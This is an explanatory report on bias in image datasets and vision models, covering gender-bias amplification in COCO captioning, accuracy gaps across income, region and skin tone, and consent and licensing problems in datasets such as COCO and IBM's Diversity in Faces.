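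- Object predicted from gender. Knives appear in 40 of the 310 images of women, or 13%. If a model reports a knife in 62 of them, or 20%, the amplification is 7 points.

A model can get a person's gender wrong because of an object they are holding, or predict a knife that isn't there because it has identified the person as a woman. Training the model to rely on the person's appearance addresses the first error but could make the second worse.

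Some of the 2017 findings still hold after the correction. Objects with a score above 0.7 towards men exceed the base rate, and they had the most amplification. But a model that guessed "man" whenever it was unsure would raise the score of every object. Knives, forks and spoons are better evidence because they leaned towards women and moved further in that direction, against the overall majority. The model must therefore have been using the objects or their surroundings.

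The base rate matters just as much for more recent captioning models. Sabir and Padró (2023), in *Women Wearing Lipstick*, counted gendered words in the captions that seven models generated for COCO images. For BLIP-2, the newest of them, men accounted for 94% of the gendered captions that mention a skateboard and 57% of those that mention a kitchen. Men accounted for 66% of its gendered captions overall, so its kitchen captions lean towards women relative to that base rate. These shares describe only the model's captions, and we would need the same shares for the human captions to know whether the model amplified the association.

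### Why equal numbers are not enough

Hendricks and colleagues found that showing a captioning model images of women more often, to balance them with images of men, did not reduce its gender errors. They used a part of COCO where men outnumber women by about 3 to 1. The share of captions that named the wrong gender was 12.83% before the change and 12.85% after.

Resampling to balance the total numbers of men and women does little because it multiplies the ratio of women to men by the same factor in every setting. Suppose that men outnumber women by 3 to 1 overall, that 90 men and 10 women appear with motorcycles, and that 100 men and 100 women appear in kitchens. Showing every woman three times gives 90 men and 30 women with motorcycles, so the model can still improve its accuracy by guessing "man" there. Kitchens now have 100 men and 300 women. Relative to men, women are still nine times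 as common in kitchens as they are with motorcycles.

Models can also learn a biased association when a dataset is balanced for the object in question. Hendricks and colleagues describe a case where white and Black people appeared about equally often in basketball images, yet models learned to use the presence of a Black person as a cue for basketball. White people were far more common in the rest of the dataset, so an image with a Black person was still more likely to show basketball. To prevent this completely, researchers would have to balance every combination of people, objects and settings, which is infeasible for a large collection.

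Gender also remains predictable from details that nobody labelled. Meister and colleagues trained a classifier to tell COCO's images of men from its images of women, then retrained it on versions with more and more of each image removed.

| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4% |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7% |
| White silhouette of the person on a black background | 74.8% |
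| Background only, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| 17 points marking the person's joints and face | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to a standard size | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the whole image | 58.0% |

The last row shows that three numbers describing only an image's overall colour are enough to do better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. The male majority alone can't produce these results, because AUC compares one image of a man with one image of a woman. The team also found similar results when they repeated the person and background experiments with equal numbers of men and women.

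An AUC of 58% is a weak signal, and a model trained for another purpose may not use a cue even if it exists. Meister and colleagues say that such cues need not lead to unequal performance. The 70.8% for backgrounds also includes some information about the person, since the rectangle covering them shows their size and position. Even so, the results weaken the case for trying to make a dataset neutral by hiding people or adjusting their numbers.

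Researchers use the term leakage for a related problem, in which a person's gender can be recovered from labels or predictions that do not mention it. For example, a model's list of "tie, skateboard, bench" suggests a man. In 2019, Wang and colleagues trained a network to obscure the image features that reveal gender. Meister and colleagues cite this work as showing that balanced numbers do not remove bias. In their own analysis of the method, 76.8% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to recognise objects, because the tennis court that hints at a person's gender also helps to identify the racket. They recommend leaving the images unaltered, reporting results separately for each group and using training methods that take the groups into account.

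### Training a captioner to look at the person

Hendricks and colleagues changed what the model learns from each photograph. They started with a standard captioning model, which writes one word at a time and learns by raising the probability of the words in human captions. They added two more losses and called the result Equalizer.

The first is the Appearance Confusion Loss. The team filled each person's outline with the image's average colour. When the next word in the human caption is "man" or "woman", the penalty is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. With the person hidden, these probabilities should be equal, even if the setting is a kitchen or a ski slope.

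The second loss, the Confident Loss, applies to the uncovered photograph. For a picture of a woman, the penalty is the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman". If the model gives 0.5 to "woman", 0.2 to "man" and 0.3 to "person", the penalty is 0.4, the same as if it gave them 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93. The loss therefore discourages the wrong gender without forcing the model to name a gender.

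The table shows the percentage of captions that named the right gender, the wrong gender or no gender.

| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: none | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Extra weight on gendered words | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
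| Confusion loss only | 51.0 | 30.4 | 18.7 | 75.3 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| Confident loss only | 56.2 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 67.6 | 4.2 | 28.3 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The ordinary model described a third of the women as men but almost never described men as women. Its overall error was only 12.8% because most of the test images show men. Equalizer cut the error for women to 13.0%, only partly because it named a gender less often. When the models did name a gender for a woman, the ordinary model was wrong 42% of the time and Equalizer 18%.

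Most of the improvement came from the Confident Loss. Adding the confusion loss lowered the error for women by another 3 points, and it also made the model write "person" for more of the men. The confusion loss may be less effective than its design suggests because the coloured patch covering each person keeps their outline. Meister and colleagues later showed that gender can be predicted from silhouettes alone with an AUC of 74.8%, so covered images still contain evidence of gender that the loss trains the model to ignore.

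The team located the point in each image that most influenced the choice of "man" or "woman", to check whether the model based its choice on the person. By one method, this point fell on the person in 37.0% of images for the ordinary model and 47.5% for Equalizer, compared with 21.0% for a random point. By another method, the figures were 42.8% for the ordinary model and 53.7% for Equalizer. Equalizer did better, but its most influential point was still outside the person in roughly half of the images.

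Some amplification remained with Equalizer. Of the human captions that mentioned a motorcycle and a person, 40% used a male word, compared with 81% of the ordinary model's captions and 65% of Equalizer's. Part of this gap may arise because people often write neutral words such as "person" or "rider". The experiment also treats the human captions as correct, although their writers sometimes guessed the person's gender. A model that writes "person" for a snowboarder whose features are hidden is arguably right even when a human caption says "man".

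### How much of the bias the data explain

Newer models learn mostly from images and text collected across the web, so COCO's ratios can account for only part of their behaviour. Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, to compare the dataset with models trained on it or on similar data. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the images that show only men or only women and whose text contains the word, then calculated the share that show women.

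They then measured the same associations in two types of model. For CLIP, which matches images with text, they tested whether each word was closer to pictures of women or pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images, they requested pictures of each kind of person and counted the women. A linear fit from the data predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias from word to word, depending on the test pictures, and 63% and 64% of the variation for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The team summarises these results as 60 to 70%.

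The 60 to 70% figure measures how well the data predict the model's bias, not how much of the bias they cause or whether the model amplifies it. Suppose women make up 50%, 40% and 30% of the pictures of three occupations in the data, and 50%, 30% and 10% in a model's output. A straight line predicts the model's figures perfectly, so the data "explain" 100% of the variation, yet the model has doubled every departure from an equal split. The line's slope, which is 2, shows this amplification.

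The unexplained 30 to 40% is equally hard to interpret. Some of it may be amplification, and some may be noise in the software's labels or in the measurement of the models. Girrbach and colleagues also point to indirect links, in which a word picks up an association from words that often appear with it. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more, so a simple non-linear relationship does not account for most of it.

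There is strong evidence that the ratios in a dataset are a good guide to which associations a model will have, but to show that the ratios cause those associations, researchers would need to train the same model again on data with different ratios. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is also indirect, because its developers trained it on parts of a larger collection that the research team expects to resemble LAION-400M. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who are not white.

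### Gender errors in current models

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six openly available models, released between 2023 and 2025, on COCO photographs of 1,065 men and 1,065 women. Each model was asked to describe each photograph in one sentence. A caption counted as wrong if it named the wrong gender or both genders, and captions with no gendered word counted as correct.

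| Model | Errors on men | Errors on women |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.09% | 1.03% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.47% | 0.56% |
| Idefics3 | 0.09% | 1.78% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.28% | 0.09% |

Each image is worth 0.09 points, so Idefics3 made 19 mistakes about women and one about men, while Qwen-VL made 11 about women and one about men. These differences are too large to be chance. The other four models made at most six mistakes about either group, and their differences could easily be chance. Phi-3.5's score is partly due to how rarely it named a gender, which it did in only 21% of its captions, compared with 91% for MiniCPM-o.

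The error rates are far lower than the 34.1% for women in 2018, but the two tests are not equivalent. Xiang and colleagues used only photographs of one person in which the captions and the 2021 gender labels agree. The 2018 test took its labels from captions alone, so it included more unclear images. Some of the drop therefore reflects clearer pictures, and the published results don't show how much. The newer models may also have seen some of these images in training.

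Clear pictures are also the least likely to reveal amplification, because it arises mainly when a model has to guess. The same models look much worse on VisoGender, a set of photographs of people at work. The researchers compared how likely each model was to continue a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her", which ruled out a neutral answer. MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men, although its captions of COCO images showed almost no difference. Phi-3.5's was 13.0 points higher for men. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 69 images of each gender, but the gaps are large enough to show that a model's low error rate on COCO captions is weak evidence of how it behaves when it must choose a gender.

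Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, searched for the source of such associations inside models of this kind. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female doctor, then changed the gender in the question. As the model processed the second question, they replaced one layer's activity with a blend that included its activity from the first. In several models, the answer shifted most when they replaced the activity of later layers that process language. But the layers with the largest effects on the answer were not reliably the best places to reduce bias. The correlation between a layer's effect on the answer and the reduction in bias from changing it was only 0.33, and changing the layer with the second-largest effect did almost nothing to reduce bias.

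The main experiment by Xiang and colleagues tested in-context learning, in which a user puts a few example images and captions in the prompt instead of training the model. When all eight examples showed men, Phi-3.5's error rate on women rose from 0.1% to 2.3%. When all eight showed women, its error rate on men rose from zero to 2.9%. This was partly because the examples led it to name a gender in about nine out of ten captions, but its error rate among captions that named one also rose. The examples hardly affected Qwen3-VL.

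Choosing examples for their similarity to the new image did not help. The pool of COCO examples contained 538 men and 267 women. With eight examples chosen this way, Phi-3.5's error rate was about 2.3 points higher for women than for men. With equal numbers of men and women in the pool, the gap was 1.3 to 1.5 points. Caption quality scores barely changed as the gender errors shifted. A researcher who uses COCO captions as prompt examples can therefore bring in the dataset's male majority without training a model, and the usual quality checks would not detect it.

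## Accuracy gaps between regions and between groups of people

Some places and groups appear far more often than others in COCO. Lighter-skinned people, for example, outnumber darker-skinned people by 7.5 to 1. Models trained on such data sometimes make more mistakes about the groups that appear less often, but not always, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately from representation.

### Why scarcity and error can come apart

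A detector recognises people by features that all groups share, such as heads, shoulders and legs. Photographs of one group therefore also help it detect the others, so having few photographs of a group may reduce accuracy for that group only slightly.

Accuracy can also differ between groups because one group appears more often in pictures that are harder. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people near the camera and 60% of distant people, whether they are men or women. If 80% of the men in the test photographs are near the camera but only 50% of the women are, the detector will find 88% of the men and 77.5% of the women. Training on more photographs of women would close this gap only if it made the detector better at finding distant people.

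In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on street scenes and found that they missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Size probably explains part of this gap, because children take up less of the picture and the detectors tended to miss small figures. But children were also only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, and they may be just as scarce in the training data. Comparing children with adults who appear equally small would help separate the effect of size from that of scarce training data.

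A common group can even have the lowest accuracy. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, tested how often CLIP ranked a picture's own caption first among thousands. It did so for 44% of pictures of children and 27% of pictures of adults, although adults were over four times as common. Captions about babies may be easier to match because fewer other captions resemble them. The counts come from the test pictures, not CLIP's training data, so the result is only weak evidence about how training on more examples affects accuracy.

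### Where the photographs come from

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) estimated which countries the photographs in Open Images and ImageNet come from. The team could locate about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. Of these, 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China and India, which together have over a third of the world's people, supplied 1% and 2%. ImageNet was similarly skewed towards the United States. The located images may not be typical of the rest, but they are unlikely to differ enough to reverse the skew.

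The team then asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Models trained on ImageNet and on Open Images were much less likely to recognise these than the bridegrooms in the standard test sets. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because the workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and so favours pictures that software already recognises. For some other categories, the models' scores were similar across countries.

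COCO's files do not include locations, but DeVries, Misra and colleagues obtained them from Flickr for some of the photographs and reported the results in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). Their map shows that COCO, like ImageNet and Open Images, severely undersamples Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. They did not publish country shares for COCO, so Shankar and colleagues' percentages should not be applied to it.

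### Household objects and income

DeVries and colleagues used Dollar Street to test whether accuracy follows the same pattern. The dataset contains photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, along with each home's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The team tested five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data, using about 20,000 images in 117 categories. They counted a system as correct if human annotators judged that any of its top five predictions matched the label.

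Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Income and country are related, so the team repeated the analysis using only the 2,221 images from India. Accuracy still rose with income, which suggests that geography does not fully explain the gap.

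One reason for the gap is that the same kind of object can look different from one home to another. All six systems labelled a piece of soap from a home in Nepal as "food", and Microsoft's added "cheese" and "bread". The other reason is that a familiar object can appear in an unfamiliar setting, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. A model that has learned to associate toothbrushes with sinks loses a useful clue there, which is another example of context skew. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found signs of both causes. Between low-income and high-income homes, diapers differed most in colour, shape and texture, while wardrobes differed most in their backgrounds.

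Researchers usually search for photographs using English words, which contributes to both problems. DeVries and colleagues found that searching Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi returned visibly different pictures from the same search in English. Collecting more photographs through English searches would not necessarily add the scenes that the Hindi search found.

Part of the measured gap may come from Dollar Street's labels, some of which describe what an object is for. In poorer homes, a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show pots used to keep food cool. If 10% of the labels from the poorest homes were like this and none from the richest, a system that named every object correctly would still show a 10-point gap. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, used software to compare the labels with the objects shown and found mismatches in 38% of cases on average. The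 software may have made mistakes, but the problem is clearly common. In addition, the annotators who judged the systems' guesses in 2019 were all in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues believe this had very little effect.

A dataset's list of categories can also exclude objects, wherever its photographs come from. Nwatu and colleagues selected the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled version of Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots. COCO's 80 categories include two of these objects, and the 40 categories in GeoDE, a dataset designed for geographic diversity, include none.

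### Newer models

The gap remains in recent models. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large vision model trained without captions and compares the model's scores by income and region with those of two earlier models.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
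| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

The gap in scores between high-income and low-income images fell from 26.9 points for SEERv2 to 21.3 for DINOv3. If we read the scores as percentages of correct answers, DINOv3 made fewer errors on both groups of images, but it made 3.3 times as many on low-income images as on high-income ones, compared with 3.0 times as many for SEERv2. A 2019 test found a gap of about 10 points, but it scored answers and grouped incomes differently, so the larger gap for DINOv3 does not mean that recognition has become less equal since then.

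*STAMP* (2026) reports a less favourable trend. Across a range of models tested on 1,600 Dollar Street images, the better models gained more accuracy on high-income homes than on low-income ones. The images come from homes with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, so they leave out the poorest homes, where the DINO models may have had the most room to improve.

Rewording a search prompt can narrow the gap without retraining the model. Nwatu and colleagues searched Dollar Street with CLIP, using descriptions such as "object that provides a place to sleep" in place of "bed". The gap between high-income and low-income homes in the share of relevant images found fell by a median of 6 points. The search also became less accurate overall, returning images such as plates and cutlery when the team wanted things that clean dishes. Prompts that combined the name and the function found more of the low-income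 images and only slightly fewer of the high-income ones. Some of the failures therefore come from the word used in the prompt rather than from an inability to recognise the object.

### Detecting people with different skin tones

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight COCO-trained detectors on street photographs from BDD100K, a driving dataset from New York and the San Francisco area. They labelled 387 pedestrians as lighter-skinned and 100 as darker-skinned, leaving out figures with an area under 10,000 pixels because skin tone was too hard to judge at that size.

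The table shows average precision at two overlap thresholds, 50% (AP50) and 75% (AP75).

| Pedestrians and measure | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, AP50 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| All, AP75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Unobstructed only, AP50 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 0.1 |
| Unobstructed only, AP75 | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |

The detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well but placed their boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people. The gap remained when the team removed people who were partly hidden, so occlusion doesn't explain it. Poor light at night doesn't seem to explain it either, because a detector trained on BDD100K had an AP75 of 63.9 for lighter-skinned people and 58.4 for darker-skinned people in daylight. At night it scored higher for darker-skinned people, but only 15 of them appeared in the night photographs.

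The sample is too small to settle the question. Wilson and colleagues cautiously calculated that a score for darker-skinned people could be wrong by 17 points. All eight detectors showed an AP75 gap in the same direction, but they shared their training data and were tested on the same 487 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate studies would be.

Differences in how the datasets are labelled may also contribute to the gap. BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while COCO's generally do not. A detector trained on COCO can therefore fail the strict test with a box that would be correct under COCO's labelling, and in a small sample one group may happen to carry more of these items. For one detector design, the AP75 gap was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K.

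BDD100K's training images contain about 3.5 times as many labelled lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so Wilson and colleagues tripled the darker-skinned group's weight in training. AP75 rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank by only about a point, well within the variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues reused the skin labels that Wilson's team had collected for 3,513 people in the training images. At the 50% threshold, their eight detectors missed an average of 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people. Three of the detectors missed a significantly larger share of lighter-skinned people. These results fit the nearly equal AP50 scores and are good evidence against a general failure to find darker-skinned pedestrians, at least among people who appear large enough in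 the images for annotators to judge their skin tone.

Garcia and colleagues, however, found a gap on COCO's own photographs. They ran the detector YOLOv5 and compared its results with the 2021 skin-tone labels. It detected 49% of darker-skinned people and 55% of lighter-skinned people. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance if they used all of the roughly 2,300 darker-skinned people in those labels. But they did not control for lighting or for people's size and position in the picture, and darker-skinned people in COCO tend to be further from the centre.

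Garcia and colleagues ran this check because they had used YOLOv5 to select people for a new dataset, in which lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by 5.1 to 1. A detector with these two rates would turn a true ratio of 4.5 to 1 into 5.1 to 1. The accuracy gap would therefore explain only a small part of the imbalance, as they concluded. Even so, a modest gap can further reduce an underrepresented group's share of any derived dataset built with a detector.

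### Removing one group from training

The studies above compare groups that differ in many ways besides size. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) changed the training data directly. They labelled perceived ethnicity and sex in 16,256 images from a standard face-detection dataset, then trained YOLOv5 leaving out one ethnic group at a time. They kept the number of training images and the test set the same, and matched the difficulty of the test images across groups. The table gives the percentage of faces found, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65.

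| Group removed from training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

The model found 83.5% of Black faces when it had trained on none, compared with 85.7% and 86.5% when another group was missing from training. This is direct evidence that the composition of training data can matter. But the model still found most Black faces, presumably because faces share so many features. It found Asian and Indian faces at least as well when it had not trained on them as when it had. Black faces had the lowest rate in every row, so including them in training did not close the gap.

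The result is less certain than the design suggests. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the team didn't publish the spread. The rate for Asian faces varied by 1.2 points between rows with no clear pattern, so some of the 2 to 3 point drop for Black faces may be noise. One person assigned all the labels, and the team tested only one type of model. They also discarded every image that contained a very small, blurred or hidden face, where training examples might matter most. They never removed white faces, so the experiment can't show what happens when the largest group is missing.

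A similar test on sex shows why a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Removing women from the training data cut the gap between the sexes from 3.0 percentage points to 1.4, but only because the share of women the model found fell from 76.0% to 74.5%, while the share of men barely changed.

### From error rates to harm

None of these studies followed a system in use. DeVries and colleagues came closest by testing commercial services, but they did not study the people who relied on those services. The tests can show that a component makes more errors for one group under stated conditions. Whether anyone is harmed depends on how the rest of the system handles those errors.

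Suppose a car's detector misses 10% of one group and 5% of another in single images, and the car has five images in which to detect each pedestrian. If the misses are independent, it will overlook about one person in 100,000 in the first group and one in 3 million in the second. If it misses the same people in every image, perhaps because of their clothes, it will overlook one in ten and one in twenty. A test on separate photographs can't distinguish between these cases. A real car may also have other sensors, and its braking may not depend on whether the detector's box overlaps a pedestrian by 60% or 80%.

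A small average gap can also hide a dangerous gap under particular conditions. Li and colleagues found that their detectors missed men and women about equally often by day (17.2% and 17.3%), but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. Test sets with more reliable labels can make comparisons between groups more trustworthy. One example is FHIBE, whose subjects consented to take part. To measure harm, researchers would also need records of what deployed systems did and what happened to the people involved.

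## Whether public and openly licensed photographs come with consent

Makers of image datasets rarely ask the people in the pictures for permission. Many instead infer that the photographs' owners had already agreed to this kind of use, because the photographs were public and the owners chose licences that allow reuse. This inference is fairly strong for photographers but much weaker for the people in the pictures, who often chose neither the upload nor the licence.

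### Four parties and four permissions

Suppose a wedding guest posts photographs on Flickr under an open licence. A laboratory adds them to a dataset, and years later a student downloads it. The parties include the photographer, the people shown (the data subjects), the dataset maker and the later user. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these parties and several others, such as the website that hosts the file. One person can be both photographer and data subject, as in a self-portrait, but the bride and groom here are only data subjects.

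The student's use raises four separate questions of permission.

| Permission | What it covers | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Downloading the file | The website, through its settings and terms |
| Copyright | Copying and adapting the picture | The copyright owner, usually the photographer |
| Data protection | Handling information about an identifiable person | The law, which does not always require that person's agreement |
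| Informed consent | Using someone's image for a purpose they understand | The person shown, or a parent |

Websites can let anyone view their images and still forbid automated downloading. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to web images with their captions. In an English-language sample, 60% of the images from the 50 most common web domains came from sites whose terms forbid automated downloading. The team uses "data consent" to mean permission from whoever owns or hosts the data, so a dataset could fully meet that standard and still contain images of millions of people who were never asked.

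### The licences on COCO's photographs

Creative Commons licences are standard copyright terms that let anyone reuse a work under stated conditions. COCO's files record a licence for each image. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, checked 59,144 COCO photographs of people against Flickr's records from 2020 and found that 57,245 (97%) had a Creative Commons licence. Over 99% of those licences required users to credit the photographer, but COCO credits none of the photographers.

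The COCO Consortium, which runs the dataset, confirmed to Harvey in 2021 that its files do not include the photographers' names. Most of the files include a web address for each image, but it leads only to the picture. To find out who took it, a user has to look up the photo's number in Flickr's database, which may fail if the photographer has deleted the picture. By Harvey's counts, about 65% of the Creative Commons images on Flickr in 2022 had licences that forbid commercial use. It is unclear whether a company breaks such a licence when it uses COCO to develop a product.

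Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MSCOCO* reproduces the consortium's terms, which state that the consortium does not own the copyright in the images. Users must follow Flickr's terms and accept full responsibility for how they use the images. The consortium does own the annotations, and releases them under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit. A student who publishes work based on COCO must therefore credit the consortium for the annotations, but can't easily credit the photographers. The terms also leave the student responsible for permissions that the dataset's makers were better placed to check.

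In *Scraping Photos*, the photographer mikecogh (2020) describes learning from a stranger's email that COCO includes his picture of a dog and two men fishing on a beach in Adelaide. He had chosen the least restrictive Creative Commons licence and accepted that his photographs could end up almost anywhere. He would have liked some notice, but was "more intrigued than annoyed". Yet COCO did not meet his one condition, a visible credit. He could not consent for the two fishermen, and he doesn't mention whether they knew about the picture.

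### How often dataset makers mention consent

In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) examined the papers and websites behind 125 datasets that show people and draw on public sources. They deliberately included the ten most cited, among them COCO, then chose 88 of the others at random and the rest because earlier projects had studied them. The study's percentages are therefore only a rough guide to the whole field.

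Only two of the 125 datasets (1.6%) came with any mention of consent. The makers of one had asked some of the people shown for consent, and those of the other had asked the copyright holders. Three datasets (2.4%) offered a way to have images removed, but only one explicitly offered it to the people shown; the other two offered it to copyright owners. About 81% of the datasets included ordinary people rather than only celebrities or public figures.

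Of the 109 datasets with images taken from the web, 36 (33%) mentioned the original licences or copyright. COCO was one of these, so by this measure its makers were more careful than most. But a mention shows only that the makers considered copyright, and COCO's missing credits show that they could do so without meeting the licence's conditions. The study may also have missed some makers who asked permission but didn't write about it, though if many had asked, more than two would probably have mentioned it.

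### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset led to a public dispute over this inference in 2019. Released that January, it contained measurements and other annotations for a million photographs of faces. IBM wanted to help researchers make face recognition fairer, since existing datasets contained too many light-skinned men. The images came from YFCC100M, a list of about 100 million Creative Commons photographs and videos on Flickr. Harvey (2021) points out in *IBM Diversity in Faces* that IBM used only images with a Creative Commons licence, so choosing an open licence made people's faces more likely to end up in the dataset.

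In March 2019, NBC News told some of the photographers that IBM had used their pictures, and many were surprised. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found that IBM had used her picture of a friend's family eating ice cream, with two toddlers in it. She said in CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* that she would have felt differently if someone had asked her first. IBM replied that the project was for research, that only verified researchers could get the data and that anyone could opt out, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

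Flickr's chief executive, Don MacAskill, argued that IBM needed no separate permission to use the photographs because the photographers had agreed to reuse when they chose a Creative Commons licence, as Make Tech Easier reported. HealthBlawg (2019) similarly objected to NBC's claim that IBM had "scraped" the pictures, since the photographers had licensed them. These are good replies to a photographer who complains that nobody asked, because an open licence exists so that people can reuse a work without asking each time.

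Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, rejected the wider inference, saying in *Use and Fair Use* that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to settle questions of research ethics. The licence came from West, not from the toddlers in the picture. Another photographer, with over 700 images in the collection, said none of the people he had photographed knew about this use.

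In the same statement, Creative Commons noted that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, can allow people to use any content freely, which is another difficulty for MacAskill's argument. By 2025, American judges had ruled in cases involving Anthropic and Meta that training on copyrighted works was fair use, though Lee and colleagues note that the companies' alleged use of pirated copies remained in dispute. If fair use covers a dataset, its makers don't need the licence and may also use pictures whose owners reserved every right. Their defence to a copyright claim would not depend on anyone's consent.

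The offer to opt out achieved little. IBM did not publish a list of the photographers, so people had to find their pictures with a search tool that NBC built and then email IBM. The tool searched by the photographer's Flickr username, which the people pictured might not know. Robitzki, in *Finders Keepers*, cites NBC's report that IBM deleted only four of one photographer's more than 1,000 pictures. Raicu, in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, recounts that IBM also did not remove pictures from copies it had already shared, and that about 250 organisations had asked for access.

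An Illinois photographer sued IBM under a state law on biometric information, seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. The claim was about collecting measurements of people's faces without their consent, which a photographer's licence can't authorise, so it did not depend on copyright.

### The Creative Commons fallacy

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, use the term "Creative Commons fallacy" for treating an open licence as consent. They cite a 2007 dispute in which Virgin Mobile used a schoolgirl's picture in an advertisement. The photographer had put it on Flickr under an open licence, but nobody had asked the girl. They see the same gap in image datasets. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long had to obtain informed consent from the people they study, but Prabhu and Birhane count no "consensual images" in six well-known image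 collections, including ImageNet and Open Images. They base this count on how the collectors gathered the images rather than on asking the people shown, some of whom may have posted the pictures themselves and might not mind.

Prabhu and Birhane also found that a lack of consent can have serious consequences. They used reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture or a face online, to match people in ImageNet to their real identities. Many were women photographed in swimwear or underwear, including teachers and professors. Prabhu and Birhane did not publish the number of matches, to avoid drawing attention to the victims, so the result shows that such matches are possible but not how common they are.

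Their paper also examined Tiny Images, a dataset of 79 million 32-by-32-pixel images. Its makers had collected the images by automatically searching the web for nouns from WordNet, the database behind ImageNet's categories, and some of those nouns were slurs. The makers estimated that 23% of the images contained people. After press coverage of the paper in 2020, they withdrew the dataset, apologised and asked others to delete their copies, though anyone who kept a copy can still use it.

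The withdrawal of Tiny Images was a success for the audit, but it is weak evidence for the argument about consent. Its makers said they withdrew it because it contained derogatory categories and offensive pictures, and because it had too many tiny images to check by hand. Most datasets that lack consent are still available. Prabhu and Birhane also cite the deletion of MegaFace, a face dataset drawn from YFCC100M, in support of their view. But according to Scheuerman and colleagues, its makers said they could no longer justify the cost of hosting it once the competition it served had met its goal. Press criticism may also have influenced them. The case against treating a licence as consent doesn't depend on why the datasets were withdrawn, because a photographer can't waive another person's rights.

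### Public to whom?

According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of its original setting, not only on whether it is secret. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Under this theory, even with licences set aside, a dataset maker could not defend reusing photographs by arguing that the people shown have lost nothing because anyone could already see the pictures.

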